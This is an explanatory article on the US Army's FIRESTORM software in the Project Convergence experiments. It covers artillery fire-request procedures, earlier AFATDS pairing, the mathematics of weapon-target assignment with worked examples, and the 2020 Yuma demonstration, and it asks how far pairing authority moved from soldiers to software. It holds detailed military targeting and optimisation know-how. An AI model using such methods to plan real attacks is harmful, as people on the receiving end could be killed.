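# FIRESTORM and automated target-to-weapon pairing in the US Army's Project Convergence

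## How the Army matched weapons to targets, and where FIRESTORM came from

FIRESTORM is US Army software that takes in reports of enemy targets and recommends which available weapon should attack each one. The name stands for Fires Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations, where "fires" means artillery, rockets and other attacks from a distance. Government engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey developed it. It became widely known in September 2020, when the Army showed it to reporters in the Arizona desert during the first of its large Project Convergence experiments on linking sensors, command posts and weapons. Officials there claimed to have cut the time from sensor data to fire order from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020).

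The Army calls any weapon or unit that a commander can send against a target a "shooter" or "effector". "Pairing" means matching a target to a shooter. Whether FIRESTORM took pairing away from soldiers depends on who did it before, and the older process already used a good deal of software.

### How a request for artillery fire travels

Artillery crews usually cannot see their targets, so someone else has to find and describe them. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, divides the work of indirect fire among a forward observer (the "eyes"), a fire direction centre (the "brain") and a firing unit (the "muscle"). The Army divides it in broadly the same way.

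The observer locates the target on a map, or by direction and distance from a known position, and radios the centre in three short transmissions. The first identifies the caller and the type of mission, the second gives the location, and the third describes the target ("Five trucks refueling in the open") and how the observer would like the guns to attack it. The centre reads each one back to catch errors. New officers learn that this message is "a request, not an order". The centre decides how to attack and tells the observer which unit will fire, how many rounds, and any changes to the request. The observer can ask for a type of shell, but the centre makes the final choice, relying heavily on the observer's description. The centre then computes the weapon settings, and the crew applies them and fires. If the observer adds "at my command", the guns wait for the observer's word before the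 first volley.

Before anyone fires, somebody must also make sure that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. Lieutenant Colonel Pat Proctor, then senior fire support trainer at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, described this step in the U.S. Army Field Artillery Branch's *Redleg Update* (2016). Doctrine gives the job to the commanders of the infantry and armoured units on the ground, though their staffs normally do it for them. The check requires a positive answer, because "silence is not consent". At its slowest, the fires cell, which is the artillery staff at brigade headquarters, calls the battalion that owns the ground, the battalion calls its companies, and each company commander calls the platoon leaders nearby. If the brigade has drawn no boundaries between its battalions, the cell has to call all of them. Clearing the airspace is a separate job.

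Proctor's averages, from four training rotations by active-duty infantry brigades, show roughly how the time was spent. They are measured from the request's arrival at the brigade fires cell to the first round. "Counterfire" means shooting back at enemy artillery.

| Step | Counterfire (min:sec) | Other missions (min:sec) | Army standard (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade fires cell | 8:47 | 8:06 | none |
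| Battalion fire direction centre | 5:14 | 3:32 | 0:35 |
| Platoon fire direction centre | 3:57 | 4:17 | 0:35 |
| Gun crew, M119A3 howitzer | 1:13 | 2:47 | 0:30 |
| Gun crew, M777A2 howitzer | 5:31 | 2:11 | 1:00 |
| Whole mission | 13:01 | 11:12 | none |

The steps add up to about 18 minutes or more, well above the totals, so some of the work must have overlapped or the averages must come from different sets of missions. Each step's share therefore can't be calculated reliably. Proctor's main point, that the brigade's step took longest, still holds. Proctor equates that time with clearing the ground and the air, so the delay did not come from choosing a howitzer. Some brigades averaged 19 minutes or longer and others 10 or less, and Proctor thought that units that kept good track of their own soldiers could reduce ground clearance to a single call between two officers.

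*Project Convergence* (Murray and Hagner, 2021) puts a traditional fire mission at 10 to 20 minutes, so 20 minutes is the slow end of the older process. General John Murray headed Army Futures Command, which ran the experiments, and Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hagner was on his staff. An armoured brigade at Fort Riley, Kansas, reported a much faster time in the same issue of the artillery newsletter. Its digital system carried missions from sensor to shooter in under four minutes on average, after about five hours spent setting up the database. That was a routing time in an exercise and may leave out much of the clearing.

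### Software was already pairing weapons with targets

The Army has for decades planned and sent fire missions with a digital system called the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). Lieutenant Colonel James Nemec and Colonel Thomas Caldwell described how a request moves through it in FA Journal (2021). The observer takes the target's position from a digital map and sends it as text. The request then passes through AFATDS computers at successive levels of command, which are "intervention points" where staff can step in. The system applies the map lines and zones that permit or restrict fire, does the gunnery calculations, and sends a fire order to the guns.

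AFATDS also paired targets with weapons. A 1995 article from ALSSA, a centre that writes shared procedures for the US armed services, described how a missile launcher spotted by an intelligence sensor would enter the system, which would automatically check it against the list of most valuable targets and match it to a weapon. FIRESTORM's central function, a quarter of a century later, was close to this.

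Soldiers also did not rework every answer that AFATDS gave them. Captains Nicholas Molnar and Joshua Herzog, who ran the Fort Riley training, wrote in the U.S. Army Field Artillery Branch newsletter that one aim was to minimise "recalculations" at every level. They wanted operators to understand what the system needed to analyse a target, "then accept recommendations". They added that the officers in charge had to understand the algorithm that set each mission's value and manage its settings closely so that the plan was workable and matched the commander's intent. So in 2014 and 2015 at least one brigade was deliberately teaching people to leave routine pairings to the machine and to exercise their judgement beforehand, through the settings. Any measure of how far authority moved after 2020 has to start from that practice rather than from manual pairing.

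The digital chain did not always work. Nemec and Caldwell found that brigades at the National Training Center in California struggled to keep observers and guns connected and went straight back to voice radio. Proctor had seen much the same in Louisiana, where some AFATDS computers in a brigade were on the secret network, some were on FM radio, and some were out of contact altogether. Operators also had to phone one another to keep two weapons from firing at the same target, C4ISRNET reported in 2020. Checks that keep shooters from duplicating one another's work or endangering friendly troops and aircraft are called deconfliction, and Murray and Hagner describe FIRESTORM primarily as a deconfliction tool that also recommends shooters.

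### Four decisions, and what it means to hold one

An attack of this kind involves at least four decisions, which official accounts often run together:

- **Identification:** that an object is an enemy. In the older process the observer judges this.
- **Attack:** that someone should attack it. The observer asks, and a commander or the commander's staff agree once the ground and air are clear.
- **Pairing:** which weapon attacks it. A fire direction centre settles this, often on AFATDS's recommendation.
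- **Firing:** the trigger pull. The gun crew fires on order, sometimes waiting for the observer's word.

Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the 2020 exercise, told reporters that the software located enemy targets and that a human then agreed to shoot. His account places a person at the attack decision but does not show whether a person also chose the weapon, because someone who agrees to attack a vehicle may simply accept whichever weapon is on the screen. If a single click approves both the target and the weapon, an observer cannot tell whether the operator thought about one, both or neither. The software can also affect which targets are attacked. Murray and Hagner credit FIRESTORM with determining a target's priority as well as its shooter, and a target near the bottom of a long list may never reach the person who approves attacks.

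A system with a **human in the loop** fires only after a person approves, while one with a **human on the loop** can proceed under the supervision of a person who can stop it. Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons is framed around human judgement over the use of force. The terms are more useful when applied to one decision at a time, because a system could require approval to fire but only supervision to assign weapons. Neither term covers how long the person has to decide, what the screen shows, or whether anyone ever refuses.

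**Pairing authority** is the power to decide which shooter engages which target, whether a person or a system holds it formally or only in practice. Suppose an officer must approve every pairing and over several months never changes one. The officer formally holds the authority, but it may have passed to the software in practice, or the software may just have been right each time. The approval record alone is not enough to tell which. It would help to know how often people overrode recommendations, whether they overrode the bad ones, and whether they could see the alternatives.

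**Delegation drift** is a gradual movement of real decision-making from people to software without an explicit decision to transfer it. Showing that it has happened requires at least two observations of the same decision, some time apart, because one exercise can show only how authority was divided between people and software that month.

The Army's own descriptions of FIRESTORM are unclear about whether the software or a person pairs weapons with targets. The U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* says the software "recommends the best shooters" and also tasks them. Ketula Patel, who managed the project at Picatinny, told the U.S. Army (2020) that it "relays the information to the best shooter" and did not mention a recommendation. Whoever receives a recommendation still decides the pairing, but when the software tasks a shooter, a person decides only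 if someone has to approve the task first.

### Project Convergence

Murray announced Project Convergence on 10 September 2020, when the first event was already under way. The Army's stated purpose, as given in *Campaign of learning* (Reinier, 2020), was to speed up combat decisions through small experiments as often as every two weeks and a large "capstone" each year. The project was also the Army's contribution to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Defense Department plan to connect all the services' sensors and weapons in one network.

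The Army designed Project Convergence in reaction to an expensive failure, Future Combat Systems, which was an earlier attempt to build a networked brigade from the ground up. Murray and Hagner recount that the Army wrote the requirements for Future Combat Systems on the assumption that the technology would mature on schedule. In Project Convergence, the Army tested immature technology in the desert first and could write formal requirements afterward if it worked. This is how FIRESTORM, a piece of laboratory software, came to have a leading part in the Army's main experiment.

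The large events to date:

- **2020:** Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, 11 August to 18 September, with more than 500 people, as Roque (2020), in *Project Convergence 2020*, reported beforehand. Demonstrations for visitors followed on 21 and 23 September.
- **2021:** several US sites, 12 October to 10 November. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) counts about 7,000 people, 900 of them collecting data, and some 107 technologies. The other services took part on a larger scale.
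- **2022:** the first event planned around allies, with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand on the list and scenarios for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.
- **2024:** Capstone 4, in California. There was no capstone in 2023.
- **2025:** Capstone 5, at Fort Irwin, California, in March.
- **2026:** Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin, scheduled for 20 to 29 July. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026) called it the largest experiment in the programme's history, with the 4th Infantry Division testing over 100 technologies, chief among them the Army's new command software, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2).

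### Where FIRESTORM came from, and how finished it was

Engineers in New Jersey had worked on FIRESTORM "for a couple years" when they brought it to his attention in July 2019, Coffman told C4ISRNET. It "needed a little bit of work", so the Army added scientists and money. It was not a "program of record", meaning a formal acquisition programme with its own approved requirements and budget. It still wasn't one a year after Yuma, when AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) placed it in the science and technology phase, under Patel at the Armament Center, the Army weapons laboratory at Picatinny.

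The government owned the code, and Coffman told The Washington Times (2020) that the Army could put programmers at the edge of the exercise and change the software on the spot, without asking a company's permission. Murray and Hagner mention nightly revisions of code at Yuma, work that would otherwise have taken months of exchanges between laboratories. This was a sensible way to develop software quickly, but results from those five weeks may come from different versions of the program.

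According to the general's article, FIRESTORM went from technology readiness level 3 to level 6 because of the conditions at Yuma. The scale, which NASA devised and the Defense Department adopted, runs from 1 to 9. At level 3, analysis and laboratory experiments have shown that the critical idea can work. Levels 4 and 5 cover components working together, first in a laboratory and then in more realistic surroundings. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment, and a desert range with live weapons plausibly qualifies. At level 7, the prototype works in an operational setting, and level 9 means the finished system has proved itself in real missions.

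Murray commanded the organisation that ran the exercise, so the rating is the Army's assessment of its own work. The scale measures whether the technology functions, not whether the recommended weapon was a good choice or whether the person approving it had examined it. Patel told AFCEA that "we don't have quantified data" on the benefit of better pairing and that simulations to produce some would come in fiscal year 2022. The working version ran mainly on Linux laptops, and the Android version lagged behind. Soldiers were to use FIRESTORM and give feedback for the first time at the 2021 event, which suggests that the operators approving its choices at Yuma were mostly engineers or other specialists.

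## What the software computed: design descriptions and the mathematics of pairing

Operators at Yuma used FIRESTORM through the Tactical Assault Kit, a map program that shows friendly and enemy forces from overhead. C4ISRNET (2020) reported that in one demonstration, a separate program called Prometheus identified targets in satellite images, their positions were added to the map automatically, and FIRESTORM then recommended a weapon. The Army has not published the algorithm that made the recommendation. The public evidence on how it worked comes from interviews with project manager Ketula Patel, remarks by several generals, and news accounts that do not always match.

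### What went in and what came out

According to C4ISRNET, the software weighed the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. *AI-Accelerated Attack* (Osborn, 2020) also lists weather, video, radio data and navigation data. The terrain came from One World Terrain, the Army's three-dimensional map data, according to AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021). Terrain and distance rule out some weapons before any finer comparison, since a tank gun needs a clear line of sight while a howitzer can fire over a hill. None of these lists includes civilians near the target, but because they are journalists' summaries, the omission is only weak evidence that the software ignored them.

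The software's outputs are better documented. Murray and Hagner described its ranking of targets. Coffman told reporters that it also recommends the best shooter, updates the shared map with friendly and enemy positions, and "missions" the effectors, which appears to mean that it sends them fire missions. C4ISRNET reported that operators could assess a recommendation and act on it with a few clicks, which sent orders to soldiers or weapons. If so, the software prepared the order and a person released it, which would explain why Army sources describe FIRESTORM both as recommending shooters and as tasking them.

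Major General John George, whose command included the Picatinny laboratory, described a similar division between software and operator. He told Osborn that FIRESTORM "makes the determination of which weapon is the safest and best", and that a human operator then says which weapons fire.

Patel told AFCEA that FIRESTORM would not take part when a tank commander sees a target and shoots at it directly, because the commander has to act in self-defence and avoid hitting friendly troops. When a tank platoon faced more targets than it could handle, the software would pass some of them to weapons outside the platoon. It could also warn the crew about a target that only a higher headquarters had seen. Osborn, however, reported that at Yuma the software's assessments had directed combat vehicles to fire on enemy vehicles. Either the team narrowed the design after 2020 or the vehicles received something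 closer to a warning than an assignment.

By 2021 the team had partly integrated FIRESTORM with the Tactical Assault Kit and Nett Warrior, a map display that soldiers carry. Patel expected to connect it to about 20 other systems for that autumn's exercise, including the Air Force's battle management network and the Army's workstation for planning air defence. Each connection could add targets, weapons or both, and the number of possible pairings grows very quickly as their numbers increase.

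### Deconfliction

Deconfliction covers several jobs that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is to stop two weapons from firing at the same target by accident. C4ISRNET reported that FIRESTORM replaced the telephone calls operators made to do this. Much of this work needs only a shared list of targets that already have a weapon assigned.

Keeping shells and aircraft apart is harder, because it depends on where each aircraft will be during the seconds or minutes that a shell is in the air. Murray and Hagner state flatly that FIRESTORM "deconflicts airspace". Coffman described the software more modestly in Stars and Stripes (2020), as giving soldiers a common picture that helped them avoid collisions. In 2021, Patel listed airspace deconfliction and predicting how air clearance would go among the capabilities that commanders' feedback would help refine. The deconfliction function therefore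 probably existed at Yuma in an early form.

The Army was still working on airspace in 2026. At Project Convergence Capstone 6, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used a different tool, the Realtime Airspace Management Suite, to cut deconfliction time from more than 45 minutes for a well-trained team to under 5, according to the U.S. Army's *When Seconds Count*. This suggests that whatever FIRESTORM did at Yuma had not solved the problem for larger formations. It does not contradict Murray and Hagner, because a division's airspace is much busier than a test range.

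Neither Patel nor the generals mentioned FIRESTORM obtaining consent from the commanders responsible for the ground around a target. That consent was part of the clearance that Proctor had blamed for the longest delay in the older process. Someone would still have to give it, unless the Army changed its rule or had cleared the whole range in advance.

### A decision tree, or a system that learns

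Patel told AFCEA that FIRESTORM chose a weapon using a decision tree with "many, many factors", which is the most specific public account of its method. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. A simple one for pairing might check whether the target is within a howitzer's range, then whether it is moving, then whether an aircraft is in the way, and each sequence of answers would lead to a recommended weapon. Engineers can write the questions themselves, or a machine learning program can derive them from past examples.

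AFCEA also reported that the 2020 version had only one "decision node", and quoted Patel as planning "a lot more" for 2021. AFCEA took this to mean that the software would consider more factors. A node in a decision tree is normally a single question, so the 2020 version may have been very simple. But the Army also uses "node" for a command post or another point on a network. Murray and Hagner use it this way when they write of linking sensors, shooters and command nodes, and Patel spoke in the same interview of running the software at several levels of command. He may have meant that one workstation produced all the recommendations in 2020, in which case the logic could have been as elaborate as it was a year later.

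Some press accounts describe a different program. Stars and Stripes reported that FIRESTORM learned to recognise enemy weapons through repeated exposure, as a human does, and judged with a level of confidence whether an object was a target. Osborn wrote that the software used machine learning and compared each new situation with a "seemingly limitless database". He speculated that it might consider which weapons had worked before at a similar range, in similar weather and against similar defences.

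The *Stars and Stripes* description fits the programs that fed FIRESTORM better than it fits FIRESTORM itself. C4ISRNET attributed target recognition to Prometheus, and George attributed it to software aboard the drone. When Coffman explained to visitors how the exercise used artificial intelligence, he described machine learning as a way to train algorithms to identify enemy forces. Osborn's version would need records of many engagements and their outcomes. A laboratory prototype had few of its own, although simulations could have supplied some. Lieutenant General Flynn, the Army's operations chief, told Osborn that the Army needed programmers on hand to change the algorithms as threats changed. That need would be less pressing if the software adapted by itself.

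Murray and Hagner's article is harder to dismiss. They wrote that FIRESTORM used "AI and machine learning" to assess the target and friendly capabilities and set the target's priority. They may have used the terms loosely, or the software may have combined a learned ranking of targets with a tree that engineers wrote to choose the weapon. Patel's account deserves more weight on the choice of weapon because Patel managed the work and described a specific structure that the team intended to check.

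The distinction affects how closely anyone can supervise the result. An engineer can follow a hand-written tree and find the answer that led to a poor choice of weapon. Patel described this sort of check for 2021, which meant going through the factors to see whether the software "provided the right recommendation". An operator with seconds to decide could do something similar only if the screen showed the reasons for a recommendation, and neither Patel nor the reporters described a screen that did.

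### The weapon-target assignment problem

Patel said the aim was to find the best shooter for any target. With several targets and a limited number of weapons, "best" is ambiguous, because the best weapon for one target may be the only useful one for another. *The Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a review of the field, dates operations researchers' work on this problem to a 1958 paper by Manne. Their standard formula illustrates the choices that pairing software has to make, though there is no public evidence that FIRESTORM used it.

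The task is to assign weapons so that the targets still standing afterwards are worth as little as possible. In symbols, minimise

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon j, where each xᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1.

- i numbers the targets and j numbers the weapons.
- Vᵢ is the value of target i, meaning how much its destruction is worth to the attacker.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys target i if it fires at it. The target's chance of surviving that shot is therefore 1 − pᵢⱼ.
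- xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j fires at target i and 0 if it does not. Any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so weapons that do not fire at a target have no effect on its chance of survival.
- Πⱼ means "multiply across all the weapons", which gives the probability that target i survives everything fired at it.
- Σᵢ means "add up across all the targets". In the main formula this gives the expected surviving value.
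- The condition after "subject to" allows each weapon to fire at one target at most.

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, use nearly the same formula but require every weapon to fire. This requirement doesn't change the lowest achievable score, because the formula has no penalty for using ammunition and another shot can never raise the surviving value.

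Commanders have reasons to hold weapons back. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, which usually replaces the single best answer with a range of trade-offs between damage and expense. Coffman told Stars and Stripes that FIRESTORM could save ammunition by choosing the weapon most likely to destroy a target in few shots, and that it might keep front-line soldiers hidden for longer by letting other weapons fire. George spoke of the "safest" weapon. These aims can conflict, and none of the officials explained how the software balanced them.

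The formula also assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently. Two howitzers that receive the same wrong coordinates will both miss, and multiplying their individual chances of missing would greatly understate the target's chance of surviving. The formula further assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If the supposed missile launcher is a fuel truck, the value assigned to it is wrong, and even a perfect calculation will send a weapon to the wrong place.

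There are about 10²⁶ ways to assign 20 weapons to 20 targets, and the assignment problem belongs to a class, called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported in 2007 that no exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Pytlak and colleagues report that recent methods efficiently solve cases with more than 10,000 of each. Five weapons and five targets give only 3,125 possible assignments, and a laptop can try them all. For a system like FIRESTORM, obtaining good values and probabilities is probably harder than doing the arithmetic.

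### Two targets and two weapons

Suppose target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 6. Weapon A has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 1 and a 0.8 chance of destroying target 2. Weapon B's chances are 0.8 and 0.2.

The better pairing sends B to target 1 and A to target 2, which leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2. A natural method is to start with the more valuable target and give it the weapon most likely to destroy it. That sends A to target 1 and leaves B for target 2, and the expected surviving value rises to 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.8. The result is worse because A is only slightly more likely than B to destroy target 1 (0.9 against 0.8) but much more likely to destroy target 2 (0.8 against 0.2).

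If target 2 is worth only 2, the swap leaves 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4. Firing both weapons at target 1 and none at target 2 leaves 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, which is slightly better.

| Assignment | Surviving value if target 2 is worth 6 | Surviving value if target 2 is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A at target 1, B at target 2 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| B at target 1, A at target 2 | **3.2** | 2.4 |
| Both at target 1 | 6.2 | **2.2** |
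| Both at target 2 | 10.96 | 10.32 |

The best answer changes when target 2's value crosses 2.25. Lowering that value from 2.5 to 2 redirects weapon A and spares target 2, without any direct edit to the pairings or new information about the weapons. Whoever sets the values therefore shapes the pairings, even if someone else approves each one.

Officers already did much of this through the settings in AFATDS. If FIRESTORM's priority ranking played the same part as the values in the formula, the software influenced the pairing before it recommended any weapon. Neither Patel nor Murray and Hagner said where the ranking came from or whether an operator could change it. Commanders would have kept considerable control over the pairings if they had entered the priorities themselves, but much less if the priorities came from a learned model or an engineer's default settings, even though the approval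 button would have been the same in both cases.

Errors in the probabilities can also change the best assignment, more easily in some cases than in others. With target 2 worth 6, the swap remains best unless B's chance against target 1 falls from 0.8 to below 0.54. With target 2 worth 2, a rise from 0.8 to 0.85 makes the swap best again, leaving an expected surviving value of 1.9, against 2.15 if both weapons fire at target 1. Few people could claim to know a weapon's chances against a particular vehicle that precisely. A screen that showed only the best assignment would make the two cases look equally certain.

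### How much better pairing is worth

In *Internetting of Fires* (2002), Olwell and Washburn of the Naval Postgraduate School in California asked whether coordinated pairing brings enough benefit to justify the network it needs. They compared the best possible assignment with simpler rules that shooters could follow without talking to one another. Their model is deliberately simple. The enemy neither moves nor shoots back, and in the main comparison all the weapons fire before anyone can see what they hit.

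When the targets are equally valuable and the weapons equally good, coordination helps surprisingly little. If ten shots are fired at ten identical targets, each with a 0.5 chance of a kill, perfect coordination puts one shot on each target and destroys five on average. If every shooter picks a target at random, some targets get several shots and others none, and the average is about 4.0 by Olwell and Washburn's formula.

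Coordination helps more when targets differ in value, weapons differ in effectiveness, some kill chances are high, and there are neither far too many weapons nor far too few. In some such cases, coordinated assignment needed only half as many weapons as the simpler rules to achieve the same result. In other cases, Olwell and Washburn found no advantage. They argued that modern warfare, with its scarce and expensive guided weapons, mostly resembles the favourable cases.

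One of their simpler rules, called "greedy", has each shooter choose the target with the largest product of value and kill chance. In the two-weapon example with target 2 worth 6, both weapons attack target 1, because 10 × 0.9 is more than 6 × 0.8 for A and 10 × 0.8 is more than 6 × 0.2 for B. The surviving value is 6.2. A rule against duplicate attacks would move B to target 2 and reduce this only to 5.8, while choosing both pairings together puts A on target 2 and B on target 1 and reduces it to 3.2. With target 2 worth 2, the rule against duplicates would exclude the best assignment, which sends both weapons to target 1, so a system could be very good at deconfliction and still choose its weapons badly.

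Engineers at Picatinny, including Patel, had studied pairing for years before FIRESTORM became known. In a 2007 conference paper, *Sensor-Target and Weapon-Target Pairings Based on Auction Algorithm*, Bogdanowicz and Coleman proposed pairing in two steps. A preliminary program would reduce all the information about weapons and targets to a table with one number for the benefit of each possible pairing. An "auction" algorithm would then find the assignment with the highest total benefit, allowing one weapon per target.

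The algorithm bids for targets on behalf of the weapons, and the price of a target rises until only one bidder remains. In the two-weapon example with target 2 worth 6, both weapons would start by bidding for target 1. Weapon A would give up 4.2 in benefit by moving to target 2 (9 minus 4.8), while weapon B would give up 6.8 (8 minus 1.2), so B outbids A for target 1, which produces the swap. In tests with up to 200 weapons and 200 targets, the method improved on the laboratory's own quick rules by 3.3 per cent on average and 12 per cent at most, and took 2.8 seconds on average on an ordinary computer of the time. Bogdanowicz and Coleman concentrated on the auction and left the table to the preliminary program, although somebody has to decide how much a radar is worth compared with a tank to produce that table.

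Patel co-authored a later method that handled this differently, published in *Optimization of Weapon–Target Pairings Based on Kill Probabilities* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and colleagues, 2013). The user stated a desired kill probability for each target, and the algorithm met those figures with as little excess firepower as possible. If a commander wanted a 0.8 chance against each target in the example, the method would choose the swap, which gives exactly 0.8 for both. If the commander wanted 0.95 for target 1, it would need both weapons, leaving none for target 2. The desired probabilities therefore serve the same purpose as target values, and somebody still has to choose them. On problems with up to 120 weapons and 120 targets, the solutions were on average 26.8 per cent better than those of greedy methods, and the computation took milliseconds.

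The laboratory had also worked on harm to bystanders. In *Quick Collateral Damage Estimation Based on Weapons Assigned to Targets*, Bogdanowicz and Patel (2015) estimated the chance that a given set of pairings would kill nearby friendly or neutral people or destroy their equipment. In *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016) included such harm among the quantities the pairing algorithm minimised. FIRESTORM's engineers therefore had methods for taking civilians into account, but the Army has not said whether any of this work went into the software. The 2013 paper lists decision trees and auction algorithms among its keywords, but that is weak evidence of a connection with the tree Patel described in 2021.

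Patel saw better pairing, as well as speed, as a benefit of FIRESTORM. Patel told AFCEA that the team was looking for the most suitable weapon and "not just using any available asset that could be the shooter". The Army had a figure for speed, 32 seconds, but none yet for the quality of the choices. Patel planned simulations in which the team would give the software a large number of targets and all the available means of attack, see which means it selected, and score the selections with a "cost metric" that measured the quality of the assignment rather than the money spent.

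A test of that kind could show that the software beats a simple rule by the software's own measure of success, but not that the measure is sensible, because a mistaken target value would distort both the selection and the score. The size of the gain would also depend on what the team chose for comparison. The 2013 results suggest that a greedy rule is easy to beat, while the laboratory's own quick rules came much closer to the best answer in 2007. The most relevant comparison for FIRESTORM would be with a trained staff using AFATDS, because that is what the Army already had.

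### Approving one pairing at a time

C4ISRNET describes operators who received a recommendation for a threat and approved it with a few clicks. Suppose that in the two-weapon example, with target 2 worth 6, the software recommends weapon B for target 1 and shows a 0.8 chance of success. An attentive operator notices that weapon A is free and has a 0.9 chance, takes the recommendation for an error and overrides it. If B then goes to target 2, the override makes the outcome worse, raising the surviving value from 3.2 to 5.8.

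It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and approve a poor pairing. Software that always took the best weapon for the most valuable target would recommend A for target 1 at 0.9, and few people would object. The loss would appear only at target 2, perhaps on another operator's screen, as an unimpressive recommendation to use B because nothing better remains. A person who sees one pairing at a time cannot judge this trade-off, however carefully they look, because it involves both pairings. The operator can still catch other errors, such as a misidentified vehicle or friendly soldiers close to the target.

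Showing the total for each of the main alternatives, as in the table above, would let a person judge the assignment as a whole. This is simple with two weapons, but with 20 the designers would have to choose a few alternatives to show out of an enormous number, and their choice would also influence the person's decision. Patel said in 2021 that the team was "still figuring out" what commanders would want to see across the different parts of their staffs, so the question was open a year after the Yuma demonstrations.

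Targets also tend to appear one after another. If target 1 appears first and an operator approves weapon A within seconds, A has fired before anyone knows that target 2 exists. Pytlak and colleagues plan over several stages and solve the problem again as new targets arrive, which allows the software to hold back a weapon for a target that has not yet appeared. If it held back A, the operator would see a recommendation to use the weaker weapon against the only target on the map. Waiting for more targets would make the comparison clearer, but it would give target 1 time to move or shoot and use up some of the time that FIRESTORM was supposed to save.

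## The 2020 demonstrations at Yuma: which decisions people made

The Army showed FIRESTORM to visitors on 21 and 23 September 2020, in a small warehouse at Yuma. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) describes ten Army operators sitting at monitors below eight large television screens. Four screens carried live video from the range, and the other four showed the Tactical Assault Kit map and related software. Two weeks later, Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy told the Hudson Institute that the people in the room were "basically the men and women in the fire direction center". In the older process, that centre decided which guns would fire.

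The scenario was a land invasion in 2035, with three phases. The Army first struck air defences from long range, then attacked the remaining launchers and command posts, and finally sent ground vehicles forward. The roles of FIRESTORM and of people varied from phase to phase.

### From a satellite image to a cannon shot

The best-documented engagement opened the demonstration on 23 September. C4ISRNET reported most of the sequence, and Government Executive's *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020) reported the fourth step.

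1. Satellites in low Earth orbit took images of the range.
2. A ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, more than 1,300 miles away, received them. It was a stand-in for the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), which the Army was still developing.
3. A machine learning program called Prometheus combined the data and identified a target.
4. The station's operator sent a message with the target's details to Yuma.
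5. The target appeared on the map in the warehouse.
6. FIRESTORM recommended the Extended Range Cannon Artillery, a prototype howitzer with a range of about 70 km.
7. Operators approved the recommendation, which took a few clicks, and the order went to the gun.
8. The gun fired at the target, 40 km away. The steps from identification to order took less time than the shell's flight.

Prometheus did work that the Army had given to large teams of image analysts. It had different developers from FIRESTORM. Earlier that year, it had supplied targets to howitzers and rocket launchers in a live test in Germany. An Army official at Yuma told C4ISRNET that its accuracy was still improving. Alexander Miller, a technology adviser to Army intelligence, was concerned that an enemy might fool it. Miller explained in Suits (2020), *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities*, that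 the system had to be able to treat an apparent tank on water as doubtful.

In some engagements, operators could send a drone to look at what Prometheus had found, which gave them a second source of evidence. Without a drone, the person confirming a target would have had to rely on the satellite data Prometheus had already interpreted, or on its label alone. Operators could call up images and live video from the map, but C4ISRNET did not report how often they did so before approving a shot.

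One of the human steps involved no judgement. The ground terminal produced eight-digit grid references, but AFATDS, the Army's artillery software, required ten digits. Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'* (2020) quotes a soldier saying that the operator had to "go in there and add a zero". An eight-digit reference identifies a square 10 metres across and a ten-digit reference a square 1 metre across, so the extra digits made the position look more exact without improving it. In typing them, the operator was not deciding whether the object was an enemy, whether to attack it, or with what.

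### Whether FIRESTORM chose the cannon

C4ISRNET reported that FIRESTORM recommended the cannon for that first shot. Government Executive's reporter, who also watched the demonstration, first mentioned FIRESTORM when describing the second phase. In the first phase, the reporter wrote, the message from Washington State reached Yuma, where "a fire command was processed." Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* gives the same sequence, but its wording is so similar to Government Executive's that the two articles probably share a source and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

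Software other than FIRESTORM could have made the pairing. According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Murray said before the event that the command hub at Lewis-McChord would process the satellite data and calculate the best weapon. In the earlier test in Germany, a program called SHOT had done this job. In Breaking Defense's *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* (2020), Willie Nelson, who led Army Futures Command's work on space, said that SHOT compared targets with the available weapons, using ranges, locations, weapon performance and priorities that people had set. It sent the resulting plan to AFATDS, where commanders could carry it out or decline it. Nelson explained human control over pairing more clearly than any official did for FIRESTORM, because he described both who set the priorities and where someone could refuse the plan.

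According to Coffman, FIRESTORM linked sensors to shooters within a division or smaller unit, while the hub in Washington State coordinated long-range fire across a theatre of war. A cannon shot at Yuma against a target detected by satellite could have involved either system, or both in turn.

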